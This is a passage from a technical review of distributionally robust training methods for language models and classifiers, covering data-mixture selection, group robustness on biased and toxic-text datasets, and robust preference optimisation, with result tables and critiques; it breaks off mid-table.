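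### DoReMi and the choice of pretraining data

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used Group DRO to choose data for a larger model. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, in its default proportions. Then they trained a second model of the same size with Group DRO, treating each source as a group and using the *excess loss*, the amount by which this model's loss exceeded the reference model's. They averaged the source weights over the run and discarded the model. Finally, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way on data sampled with the averaged weights.

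The new weights raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the large model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including those that lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need fewer examples, and that what the model learns from the rest transfers to other sources.

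This is weak evidence for worst-case training itself. The final model is not trained on a worst-case objective, and the main comparison is with The Pile's default proportions, which its makers had set by rough judgement. The robust model with 1 billion parameters, trained with Group DRO, did worse than an ordinary model on every source. Its source weights also improved the 8-billion-parameter model less than those from the 280-million-parameter version, and favoured a different web source.

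### Data mixing in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons were unfavourable to DoReMi. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. DoReMi's average perplexity was 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than that of training on equal shares of each source in three combinations, and 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points higher in the others. They attribute such failures to inaccurate assumptions about how sources interact. DoReMi's update in effect assumes that training on one source changes the loss on that source only.

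In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. They started DoReMi from three mixes and ranked 15 methods on coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. The table gives average ranks (1 is best) at the largest scale. "Scarce data" means training has to repeat some sources.

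| Starting mix | Ample data: as it was | Ample data: after DoReMi | Scarce data: as it was | Scarce data: after DoReMi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| Proportional to size | 10.4 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Hand-set mix from OLMo | 9.5 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 |

DoReMi made every starting mix worse. The best of the existing methods was UniMax, a simple rule that keeps shares as equal as possible while capping how often any source repeats. It ranked 3.8 with ample data and 3.7 with scarce data. The small models in this test probably had about 550 million parameters, which may have hurt DoReMi, since Xie and colleagues had already seen Group DRO get worse as the small models grew. Even so, DoReMi is hard to rely on when it depends so much on the size of its small model.

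Developers of recent open models have moved to a different approach. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI mixed data for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers train many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, fit a regression that predicts performance on each of 52 tasks, and choose the mix with the best predicted average. A cap limits repetition, and a KL penalty keeps the mix near the sources' natural proportions. They recommend at least 75 small runs for 24 topics, whereas DoReMi needs two. They did not use DoReMi, partly because fixed mixes are simpler to implement and partly because its update rule had been criticized earlier.

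This objective no longer includes the worst case. A data mix can score well on average while one task gets worse, so a developer who cares about that task would have to add a constraint. DoReMi is now used mainly as a baseline, for example in *CausalMix* (2026).

The choice of groups may matter as much as the method that weights them. *R&B* (2025) regroups training examples by meaning instead of using their original categories. On one collection of instructions, this improved most of the mixing methods by 5% to 8%.

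### A test on demographic categories

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, applied worst-case training to social stereotypes. They fine-tuned four small models from the BERT family to fill in missing words in 157,076 template sentences about gender, race or religion. Their method, RobustDebias, forms groups from the model's internal representations, giving extra weight to rarer categories, and then trains on the highest losses in each group.

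They measured the results with StereoSet, a test that counts how often a model prefers a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Model | ERM | Group DRO | RobustDebias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 59.15 | 59.75 | 52.25 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 | 58.61 | 54.91 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 | 58.76 | 53.78 |
| ALBERT | 62.35 | 60.59 | 55.92 |

RobustDebias came closest to 50% on all four models. Group DRO helped RoBERTa considerably but made little difference to BERT. Group DRO's weak results may be partly due to the choice of groups. Each group is a category of bias, such as gender or religion, so sentences about women and sentences about men are in the same group. Equalising the loss across groups therefore doesn't train a model to treat women and men alike.

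The comparison may not test Group DRO at all. The paper's formula for it weights each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch, and the weighted sum equals the ordinary average loss. Either the code differs from the formula, or the gaps between the first two columns come from chance. The size of chance differences is hard to judge because the main text reports one training run per method and the appendix reports an average of five. The study also doesn't measure worst-group accuracy, so it cannot show whether any of these models became more reliable for the people the sentences describe.

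## Experiments with a trained adversary when the groups are unknown

When the groups are unlabelled, a DRO method has to find them. One way is to use a *trained adversary*, a second neural network that weights examples by their content as well as their loss. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) trained one without using protected features such as race or sex, and reported better results for the worst-off protected groups on several datasets. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig developed two versions for text.

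### P-DRO

In *parametric DRO* (P-DRO), which Michel and colleagues introduced in 2021, the adversary is a language model. It takes a label marker followed by the text and assigns the pair a probability q(x, y). Training adjusts the adversary to raise the classifier's expected loss under q, within a KL limit, and adjusts the classifier to lower it. Training the two models directly on this objective fails for several reasons, and each part of the method addresses one of them.

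If the classifier is trained on texts that the adversary generates, a poor adversary will teach it nonsense with arbitrary labels. *Importance weighting* avoids this by keeping the real training examples and multiplying each one's loss by q(x, y)/p(x, y), where q is the adversary's distribution and p is the data's. Since p is unknown, Michel and colleagues replace it with q₀, the same language model trained normally on the data. The loss on an example that is three times as probable under q as under q₀ is then multiplied by three. The adversary starts as a copy of q₀, so every weight starts at 1 and training begins as ERM.

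The KL limit is also hard to enforce, because moving a language model back inside a KL ball after each update is itself a difficult optimisation problem. P-DRO therefore replaces the limit with a penalty, τ × KL(q‖p). If the ratio p/q₀ is treated as constant, the ideal adversary q* then weights the training examples in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), as in the earlier derivation of exponential weights. P-DRO trains the language model q to approximate q* by minimising KL(q‖q*).

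That divergence is an average over texts drawn from q, which makes its gradients erratic, and computing it requires p. Michel and colleagues minimise KL(q*‖q) instead, which is the same as minimising

L_adv = −(1/Z) × average over training examples of exp(ℓ/τ) × log q(x, y)

where Z is the average of exp(ℓ/τ), estimated from recent batches. This is ordinary language-model training with more weight on the examples that the classifier handles badly. The reversal is a crude approximation, since the two directions have different solutions when the language model can't match q* exactly.

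The penalty and reversed divergence made training more stable in a toy problem with two domains, one 50 times as common as the other. ERM was 49.8% accurate on the rarer domain. Training the model directly against the adversary without a KL limit diverged. An approximate KL limit raised worst-domain accuracy to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points over ten runs. The penalty and reversed divergence raised accuracy to 64.3% and cut the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

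The last problem is deciding when to stop training. Average validation loss favours models that rely on misleading cues, and computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels. *Minmax* selection instead uses the adversaries saved during training. It scores each saved classifier by its highest weighted validation loss under any saved adversary and picks the classifier with the lowest score. If classifier A has losses of 0.3 and 0.9 under two adversaries, and B has 0.5 and 0.7, Minmax picks B because its highest loss is lower.

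Some saved adversaries put almost all their weight on a few examples, because a penalty doesn't guarantee that the KL divergence stays below any limit. Minmax discards adversaries whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10, the value for an adversary that spreads its weight evenly over a tenth of the data. The same procedure chooses settings such as the adversary's learning rate.

### RP-DRO

P-DRO has to compute the probability of every token in every text, which is slow, and it has several settings to tune. In 2022, Michel and colleagues replaced the language model with a network that outputs a single score f(x, y) for each example. They call this method RP-DRO, and Michel's thesis calls it R-PDRO. In a batch of n examples, the weights are

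r_i = exp(f(x_i, y_i)) / [exp(f(x₁, y₁)) + … + exp(f(xₙ, yₙ))]

and the classifier minimises, while the adversary maximises,

(sum of r_i × ℓ_i) − τ × (sum of r_i × log r_i)

The second sum equals the KL divergence from equal weights minus a constant, so it discourages uneven weights. Dividing by the batch total makes the weights sum to 1. Both networks take one gradient step per batch.

The four examples used earlier have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. At temperature 1, an adversary free to choose any weights puts 67% of the weight on the last example. Suppose instead that the adversary can only recognise dialect, and that the first and last examples share one. Their average loss is 1.05, against 0.25 for the other two, so the adversary puts 69% on that dialect, or 34.5% on each example. If the last example is mislabelled, it therefore has about half the influence it would have with the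 unrestricted adversary.

As with CVaR, rare groups need larger batches. In a test where one group made up 2.5% of the data, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5% with batches of 4 to 44.2% with batches of 64.

### A planted cue and toxic tweets

Michel and colleagues built the first test, BiasedSST, from short film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the training and validation data, they put "so ," at the front of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. This cue doesn't change the opinion, but it predicts the label very well. The two labels, with and without the cue, make four groups. The 2022 paper says that the cue is associated with positive reviews, but its examples of the rare group are positive reviews with the cue, which fits the 2021 description. The classifier is a BiLSTM, a small recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions.

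The second test uses a BERT classifier and FDCL18, a dataset of about 100,000 tweets labelled normal (54%), abusive (27%), spam (14%) or hateful (5%). In such data, toxic labels correlate with features of minority dialects, and classifiers amplify the correlation. An automatic tool sorts the tweets into four varieties of English, and combining these with the four labels gives 16 groups. For testing, Michel and colleagues merged the groups with fewer than 100 examples.

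The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. KL-DRO weights each example by its loss, and Group DRO receives the true groups. The other methods use no group labels, even to choose between models.

| Method | BiasedSST worst group | BiasedSST average | FDCL18 worst group | FDCL18 average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 2.15 | 95.09 | 19.57 | 81.56 |
| KL-DRO | 28.11 | 92.45 | 17.54 | 81.20 |
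| P-DRO | 34.98 | 84.21 | 30.25 | 79.91 |
| RP-DRO | 50.70 | 86.60 | 53.52 | 76.62 |
| Group DRO | 67.71 | 77.91 | 55.23 | 72.43 |

On BiasedSST, ERM learned almost nothing except the cue. Its scores were close to those of a classifier that labels a review negative exactly when it begins with "so", which would score 95% on average and 0% in the two rare groups. RP-DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points to 50.7%, which is still about what random guessing between two labels would score.

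RP-DRO's average accuracy was 8.5 points below ERM's on BiasedSST and 4.9 points below on FDCL18. Group DRO's was lower still, at 17.2 and 9.1 points below ERM's. Some loss on BiasedSST is unavoidable because the average keeps the training proportions, in which the cue predicts the correct label 95% of the time. If the cue were equally common in both classes, the accuracy of a classifier that used only the cue would fall to 50%.

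On FDCL18, RP-DRO came within two points of Group DRO without dialect information. Its results on images were weaker. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it reached 55.8% in the worst group, against 40.3% for ERM and 89.2% for Group DRO. On Waterbirds, it beat KL-DRO by only about a point.

The FDCL18 gain may also have little to do with dialect. Since each group combines a dialect with a label, a model that predicted "hateful" and "spam" more often could do better in its worst group without treating any dialect differently. Training with balanced labels would test this, but Michel and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. Accuracy is also measured against the annotators' labels, so it can't show whether a model wrongly flags harmless tweets that the annotators had also marked as abusive.

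P-DRO did better on DWMW17, a set of 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neither. It scored 69.1% in the worst group, against 53.2% for ERM and 74.5% for Group DRO, with no loss of average accuracy. But 76% of these tweets are labelled offensive, and ERM's average accuracy was 69.4%. Always answering "offensive" would score higher than ERM if the test data had the same mix of labels. Either the classifier was weak or the average gives the labels different weights.

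### Why a limited adversary might help

To test whether random label errors mislead a trained adversary less, Michel and colleagues added label noise to BiasedSST and trained one configuration of each method. According to Michel's thesis, 20% noise lowered RP-DRO's average accuracy from 88.0% to 75.9% and KL-DRO's from 83.1% to 57.2%.

The paper describes the noise as replacing labels with random ones. At a 50% rate, this would leave three quarters of the labels correct, yet every model fell to chance, so the experiment probably flipped the labels instead. If so, KL-DRO may have collapsed because it trained mostly on wrong labels. Its KL radius of 1 let it put all its weight on any 37% of the data. If that portion included all the flipped labels, which were 20% of the data, more than half of its labels were wrong.

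The experiment doesn't include ERM, so it doesn't show whether RP-DRO tolerates noise better than ordinary training. Michel notes that the noise seems to lower RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy. The experiment also covers only random errors, not the systematic ones that a network can learn.

The examples each method favours provide more direct evidence. After one pass through BiasedSST, Michel and colleagues examined the 10% of validation reviews with the highest RP-DRO weights. Positive reviews with the cue made up 26% of these, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest losses, which KL-DRO would favour. Such reviews are about 2.5% of the data, so they could make up at most roughly 25% of any tenth, and RP-DRO's adversary must have given high weights to nearly all of them. The high-loss reviews were often just hard to judge, such as a negative one that reads "an absurdist comedy about alienation,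 separation and loss".

A large enough adversary could still memorise individual errors, so Michel and colleagues propose that it is limited by being trained at the same pace as the classifier. In a toy problem with two domains, they let the adversary take up to 100 steps for each step of the classifier. Worst-domain accuracy fell as the number of extra steps rose, and fell further with larger adversaries.

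This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because extra steps also made training unstable. In a toy problem with a linear classifier and a linear adversary, the game has a well-defined solution, which the two reached reliably when they took turns. With 100 adversary steps per turn, training didn't converge. The toy problem also had no added label noise, so it couldn't test whether a slower adversary ignores errors.

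In P-DRO, the adversary's slow learning seems to restrain it more than the KL penalty does. The penalty's temperature was usually 0.01, at which a difference of 0.1 in loss multiplies an example's weight by about 22,000. A temperature that low should make the adversary concentrate on a few examples with very high loss, but raising or lowering it tenfold changed worst-group validation accuracy by at most five points. Raising or lowering the adversary's learning rate tenfold reduced that accuracy by 16 to 19 points.

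The adversary doesn't need to be a good language model. A recurrent adversary with a perplexity of 227 gave 43.7% worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST, compared with 35.0% for the usual adversary, which has a perplexity of 50. With five runs, this difference could be due to chance.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) explicitly limits the adversary. It assumes that, among examples with the same label, a simple rule separates the groups that matter. The adversary is a very small network that receives the classifier's internal features and the label, and it is penalised for complexity. In theory, the error in estimating the worst-case loss from n examples shrinks roughly as √((γ + C)/n), where γ is the complexity allowed to the adversary and C depends on the classifier. This bound doesn't help if a simple rule also picks out the mislabelled examples, because the method would then accurately estimate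 the wrong worst case.

The paper also varies the strength of the penalty, which is a better test than adding steps of whether limiting the adversary helps. On two image datasets, the share of favoured examples that came from the true rare groups was larger for the limited adversary than for CVaR. When the penalty was weakened, this share fell close to CVaR's level.

### How much comes from choosing the model

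A training run produces many versions of a classifier, and the choice between them can matter more than the training method. In one P-DRO configuration on BiasedSST, with the same training throughout, choosing by average validation error gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%, choosing by Minmax gave 32.2%, and choosing with the true groups gave 51.0%.

ERM also benefits from better model selection. When Michel and colleagues used known groups in the FDCL18 validation data to choose the model, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 19.6% to 34.1%, higher than the 30.3% that P-DRO reached without known groups. The same selection method raised KL-DRO to 43.1% and P-DRO to 47.6%, which is 13.5 points above ERM. RP-DRO reached 53.5% without known groups, the strongest evidence here that a trained adversary improves accuracy beyond what better selection achieves.

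Knowing the groups doesn't always help. On DWMW17, it made no difference to ERM's score and lowered P-DRO's from 69.1% to 63.1%. This may be because small validation groups give noisy estimates.

A batch-size comparison in Michel's thesis raises more doubt about the BiasedSST result. In it, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 33.0% and an average of 92.4%, compared with 2.2% and 95.1% in the main results. The thesis doesn't state the stopping rule for this comparison, but a different rule is the most likely explanation for the change. RP-DRO scored 44.2% in the same comparison with the same batch size, so its advantage over ERM was 11 points, compared with 49 in the main results. The experiments lack a control in which the ERM model is chosen with the adversaries that Minmax uses for the other methods.

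Minmax itself relies partly on group labels, because Michel and colleagues checked the log 10 threshold on BiasedSST by measuring accuracy in the known groups. They then used the same value on FDCL18, where it evidently worked well enough, but a developer with a very different dataset would have no way to check it.

No selection rule can work without some assumption about the groups, as *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) proves. If all of a classifier's errors form one group and everything else forms another, its worst-group accuracy is zero, even if it makes only one error. Minmax avoids this only by assuming that the relevant groups resemble those that its saved adversaries favoured.

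Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, infer groups in the validation data and choose the model that does best on the worst inferred group. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that a method without group labels beat last-layer retraining with labelled validation groups on MultiNLI, the inference dataset used in the Group DRO tests. Many comparisons still use the true groups to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, chooses every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but the results overstate what a developer without those labels would achieve.

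### Tests beyond BiLSTMs and planted cues

The cue in BiasedSST is a single word in a fixed position, so it is far easier for an adversary to find than most real groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also tests a BERT classifier on CivilComments, the real online comments described earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 57.2 | 92.3 |
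| CVaR | 60.2 | 92.3 |
| Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments | 67.7 | 91.7 |
| Limited adversary | 68.9 | 91.0 |
| Retraining with more weight on a first model's errors | 69.4 | 90.8 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 88.5 |

The limited adversary came close to Group DRO, and its average accuracy was higher. But balancing the two labels achieved almost all of the gain without an adversary, and retraining on errors did slightly better. On this dataset, the main difficulty seems to be that toxic comments are rare.

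*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) used a stronger classifier, DeBERTa-Base. Its adversary sorts examples into groups instead of weighting them one by one. It gives each example a probability of belonging to each group and changes these probabilities to make the worst group's loss as high as possible. The adversary's updates alternate with the classifier's, which train it on the worst groups. The adversary starts from clusters of similar errors because, if it started from random groups, it could put every example in the same one, which would reduce the method to ERM.

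On MultiNLI, AGRO raised accuracy on the pairs where negation is misleading from 75.8% to 82.3%. Group DRO, which received those groups, reached 84.2%. High word overlap between the two sentences is a second misleading cue in MultiNLI. On the pairs affected by it, AGRO scored 51.8%, ERM 45.5% and Group DRO 43.1%. A developer who labels one cue can therefore miss another, and finding groups automatically is most useful in such cases. AGRO's average accuracy was 1.7 points below ERM's.

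Model selection explains less of this result. Choosing the ERM model by its accuracy on the negation pairs raised its score to 78.0%, still 4.3 points below AGRO. Selection mattered much more for another method that finds groups by clustering, raising its score from 54.3% to 76.0%.

AGRO's results were less convincing on CivilComments. On toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people, accuracy rose from 53.1% with ERM to 66.2% with AGRO, but Group DRO with the two labels as its groups reached 78.4%. All three groups in this comparison consist of toxic comments, so a model could raise its accuracy on them by flagging more comments of every kind. The comparison doesn't include how often each model wrongly flagged harmless comments about the same people.

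Paranjape and colleagues also tested models on data from other sources. Across seven inference datasets, AGRO's average relative gain in accuracy over ERM was 3.0%. Most of that gain comes from one very hard dataset, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.9%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Without that dataset, the average gain is 0.9%.

AGRO has the practical advantage that people can inspect its groups. When Paranjape and colleagues showed annotators four members of a group and two new examples, the annotators identified which new example belonged to the group 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One group in MultiNLI paired antonyms with the label "contradiction", and a developer could address that cue by collecting counterexamples.

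All these classifiers are small by current standards, and it is uncertain whether a trained adversary would help a large generative model. Misleading correlations also affect generative models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted correlations in the training data of language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Stronger correlations made the models worse at recalling facts about known people and less likely to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar ones. Larger models in this range were no more resistant. Planted correlations could be used to test a trained adversary, because researchers know which examples follow them.

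*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simpler form of worst-case weighting to safety training. The model learns to prefer safe responses when given harmful prompts, even after small changes to the vectors that represent those prompts. Earlier methods weighted all examples equally. This one uses the worst-case weighting within an f-divergence set, such as a KL ball, so rare prompts with a high loss count for more. It has no second network to distinguish a systematic weakness from a badly chosen response, so label errors could distort its training as they can with KL-DRO.

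## Experiments on worst-case objectives in preference training and prompt choice

Preference training teaches a chat model which answers people prefer. A person, or a second model trained to imitate people's judgements, compares answers to the same prompt. The data reflects the tastes of particular judges on particular prompts, but the finished model is also used by people with other tastes and on other prompts. Researchers have therefore tried worst-case training at this stage too, mostly on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

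### Direct preference optimisation

Most of this work builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref(y | x) the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. DPO computes a margin

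M = β × [log(π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))]

and minimises the loss log(1 + exp(−M)). The margin shows how much more training has favoured the preferred answer than the rejected one. The constant β sets the scale. With a larger β, the model can reach the same margin while staying closer to the frozen copy.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer y⁺ by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2. The margin M rises from 0 to 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. In the statistical model behind DPO, a judge picks y⁺ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−M)), which is 62% here.

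This data can shift in several ways. Users may send new kinds of prompts, which is covariate shift. Their tastes may also differ, so that the better answer changes while the prompt stays the same. When asking for help with stress at work, for example, one user may want sympathy and another a list of practical steps. Tired annotators and near-ties between answers add errors to the labels, as does a reward model when it supplies them.

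Robust DPO replaces the average loss with a worst case over an uncertainty set Q:

minimise over θ the maximum over q in Q of E over (x, y⁺, y⁻) from q of log(1 + exp(−M))

The methods differ mainly in what they let the adversary change.

### Changing the whole preference distribution

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary alter the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels. Its KLDPO method uses a KL ball and weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ). Its WDPO method uses a Wasserstein ball and approximates it by penalising the model when small changes to an input change the loss sharply.

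They first tested both on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A classifier scored texts for emotion, and they labelled pairs using a mixture of its scores, weighted 90% fear and 10% anger. At test time they raised the weight on anger. DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger rose, while the robust models stayed steady. The shift was artificial, and the same classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

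A second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained on preferences derived from two qualities and tested on five, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. However, ArmoRM again both labelled the training preferences and scored the results, and its scores for different qualities are probably correlated. In one run, the training qualities were correctness and helpfulness. The robust models beat DPO on those too, so part of the gain is unrelated to shift and may instead come from DPO overfitting.

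The last test avoids the problem of a shared judge. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers ranked by ArmoRM, then tested it on six standard benchmarks. KLDPO did much better than DPO on two of them. But Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, also trained this model with ordinary DPO on answers scored by ArmoRM, which gives a second baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | DPO, Jian and Yang |
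| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

The second DPO model comes within 3 points of KLDPO on every benchmark. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differ, but it suggests that most of KLDPO's advantage came from a weak baseline. A score of 3% on MATH also suggests that the baseline was weak. On MuSR, KLDPO scored 8 points lower than the baseline that Xu and colleagues trained themselves.

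### Changing only the ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and answers fixed and let the adversary change only how the answers rank. Their training data ranks four answers per prompt. The ordinary listwise loss treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. The adversary may replace the recorded ranking with any other, with probability ρ. There are 24 rankings of four answers, but the worst one is always the reverse of the model's own current order, so the method only needs to sort the answers:

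robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the recorded ranking + ρ × loss on the reverse of the model's ranking

With two answers, this becomes the DPO loss plus ρ × M whenever M is positive. Jian and Yang use the same formula in their method and show that this loss is lowest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.05 that is 2.94, where the model gives the preferred answer a 95% chance of winning. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point and keeps pushing M up, so in practice this kind of robustness limits overconfidence.

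Wu, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after corrupting some of the training rankings by either swapping the two answers with the closest scores or moving a worse answer into first place. The table gives Kendall's τ on clean test rankings. A τ of 1 means the model orders every pair of answers correctly, and −1 means it reverses every pair.

| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Ordinary listwise | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
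| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong winner in 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong winner in all | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The differences are small. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.362 means that the model orders 68% of pairs correctly, and 0.347 means 67%. With the wrong winner in 40% of rankings, a radius of 0.05 raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by less than half a percentage point. The gain was clearest when every training ranking had the wrong winner, a condition no real dataset should resemble. A radius of 0.10 did worse than ordinary listwise training in every row. KLDPO fell below DPO in both wrong-winner rows, as expected, since it gives more weight to mislabelled examples.

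In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote its own answers during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4, which had not supplied the reward, then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. It chose the trained model's answer 23.8% of the time without robustness and 28.9% with ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.02 and 0.10, the figures were 24.2% and 25.8%, close to the 24.6% for the model before this training. Wu, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the radius ρ needs tuning, which requires test data that resembles the unknown future use.

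### Changing groups, prompts and labels separately

In Jian and Yang's method, TPO, the adversary may alter the shares of groups in the data, shift the vectors that represent a prompt, and flip a small fraction of the preference labels, with a separate limit on each kind of change. They tested TPO on the same emotion data as Xu and colleagues, with groups formed by automatic clustering. They created distribution shifts by changing the group shares, replacing words in prompts with synonyms, and changing the mixture of two reward functions that determines which answer is better. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, including versions of TPO with only one part switched on.

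| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, labels only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Full TPO | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

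Full TPO beats DPO throughout and doesn't lose average accuracy on unshifted data (86.95% against 86.87%). The prompt part helps most under every shift, even the group and preference shifts that the other parts are meant to handle. TPO's largest gain over DPO, 7.3 points, comes with no shift. Making the model less sensitive to small changes in its input seems to help it generalise across all the tests.

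The benefit also depends on the base model. On Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO had lower average accuracy than DPO in all five settings. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy preference data. Under the combined shift, which isn't quite what it was designed for, Dr. DPO did worse than DPO on both models. It did well when Jian and Yang flipped a small share of the training labels.

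On the six benchmarks used earlier, the best TPO setting for Llama-3.1-8B raised IFEval from 75.4% to 79.6%. The other five scores rose by 1.2 points or less.

### Worst cases during online training

The methods so far mostly learn from a fixed set of answers. In *online* training the model keeps producing new ones, and a reward model scores them. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, build on an algorithm called REBEL. The current model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, and the update minimises

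([change in log π(y₁ | x) − change in log π(y₂ | x)]/η − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])²

where r is the reward and η a step size. If the rewards are 2.0 and 1.5 and η is 1, the update should raise the log-probability of the first answer by 0.5 more than that of the second. The robust version takes the worst case over the distribution of prompts, answer pairs and reward differences.

Sahu and Wells allow for errors in the reward, but their analysis assumes that these errors average to zero for any given prompt and pair of answers. A reward model that always overrates long answers breaks this assumption, and consistent errors like this are the ones a model can learn to exploit. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust methods on the two tests with a shared judge that Xu and colleagues devised, and on HH, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The two tests with a shared judge have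 the weaknesses noted earlier.

Their theoretical contribution is clearer. For ordinary DPO, the bound on the squared error in the model's parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Xu and colleagues could prove only a 1/√n rate for robust DPO, so a hundred times more data would cut the bound tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Sahu and Wells prove the faster rate for their method. They also point out a gap in the earlier proof, which applies a bound for parameters fixed in advance to parameters chosen using the data. All these results assume a much simpler model than a neural network.

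Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply a worst-case objective to parts of answers. Their method, DRTO, extends the reinforcement learning algorithm RTO, which gives every token its own reward. DRTO cuts each answer into at most eight spans, at points where the model's chosen token had a probability below 5%. It averages the loss within each span, and the adversary then reweights the spans in a batch using a KL or chi-squared set. A span's loss is high when its tokens earned less reward than expected, so DRTO learns more from the weaker parts of answers.

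Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and tested it on school problems, the same problems in a different prompt format or in Spanish, and the harder problems of MATH-500. This is one of the better tests because the shifts come from existing benchmarks and the score depends on correct answers rather than a reward model. DRTO beat RTO by 4.4 points on MATH-500 and did at least as well on the other four mathematics tests, but it took about 17% longer to train.

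However, the uncertainty set cannot explain all of these gains, because reweighting English spans never produces a Spanish problem. The gains on unfamiliar problems must come from better training in general.

The coding results, with Qwen3-8B, are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 84.76 | 69.40 | 40.54 |
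| DPO | 78.05 | 70.60 | 24.13 |
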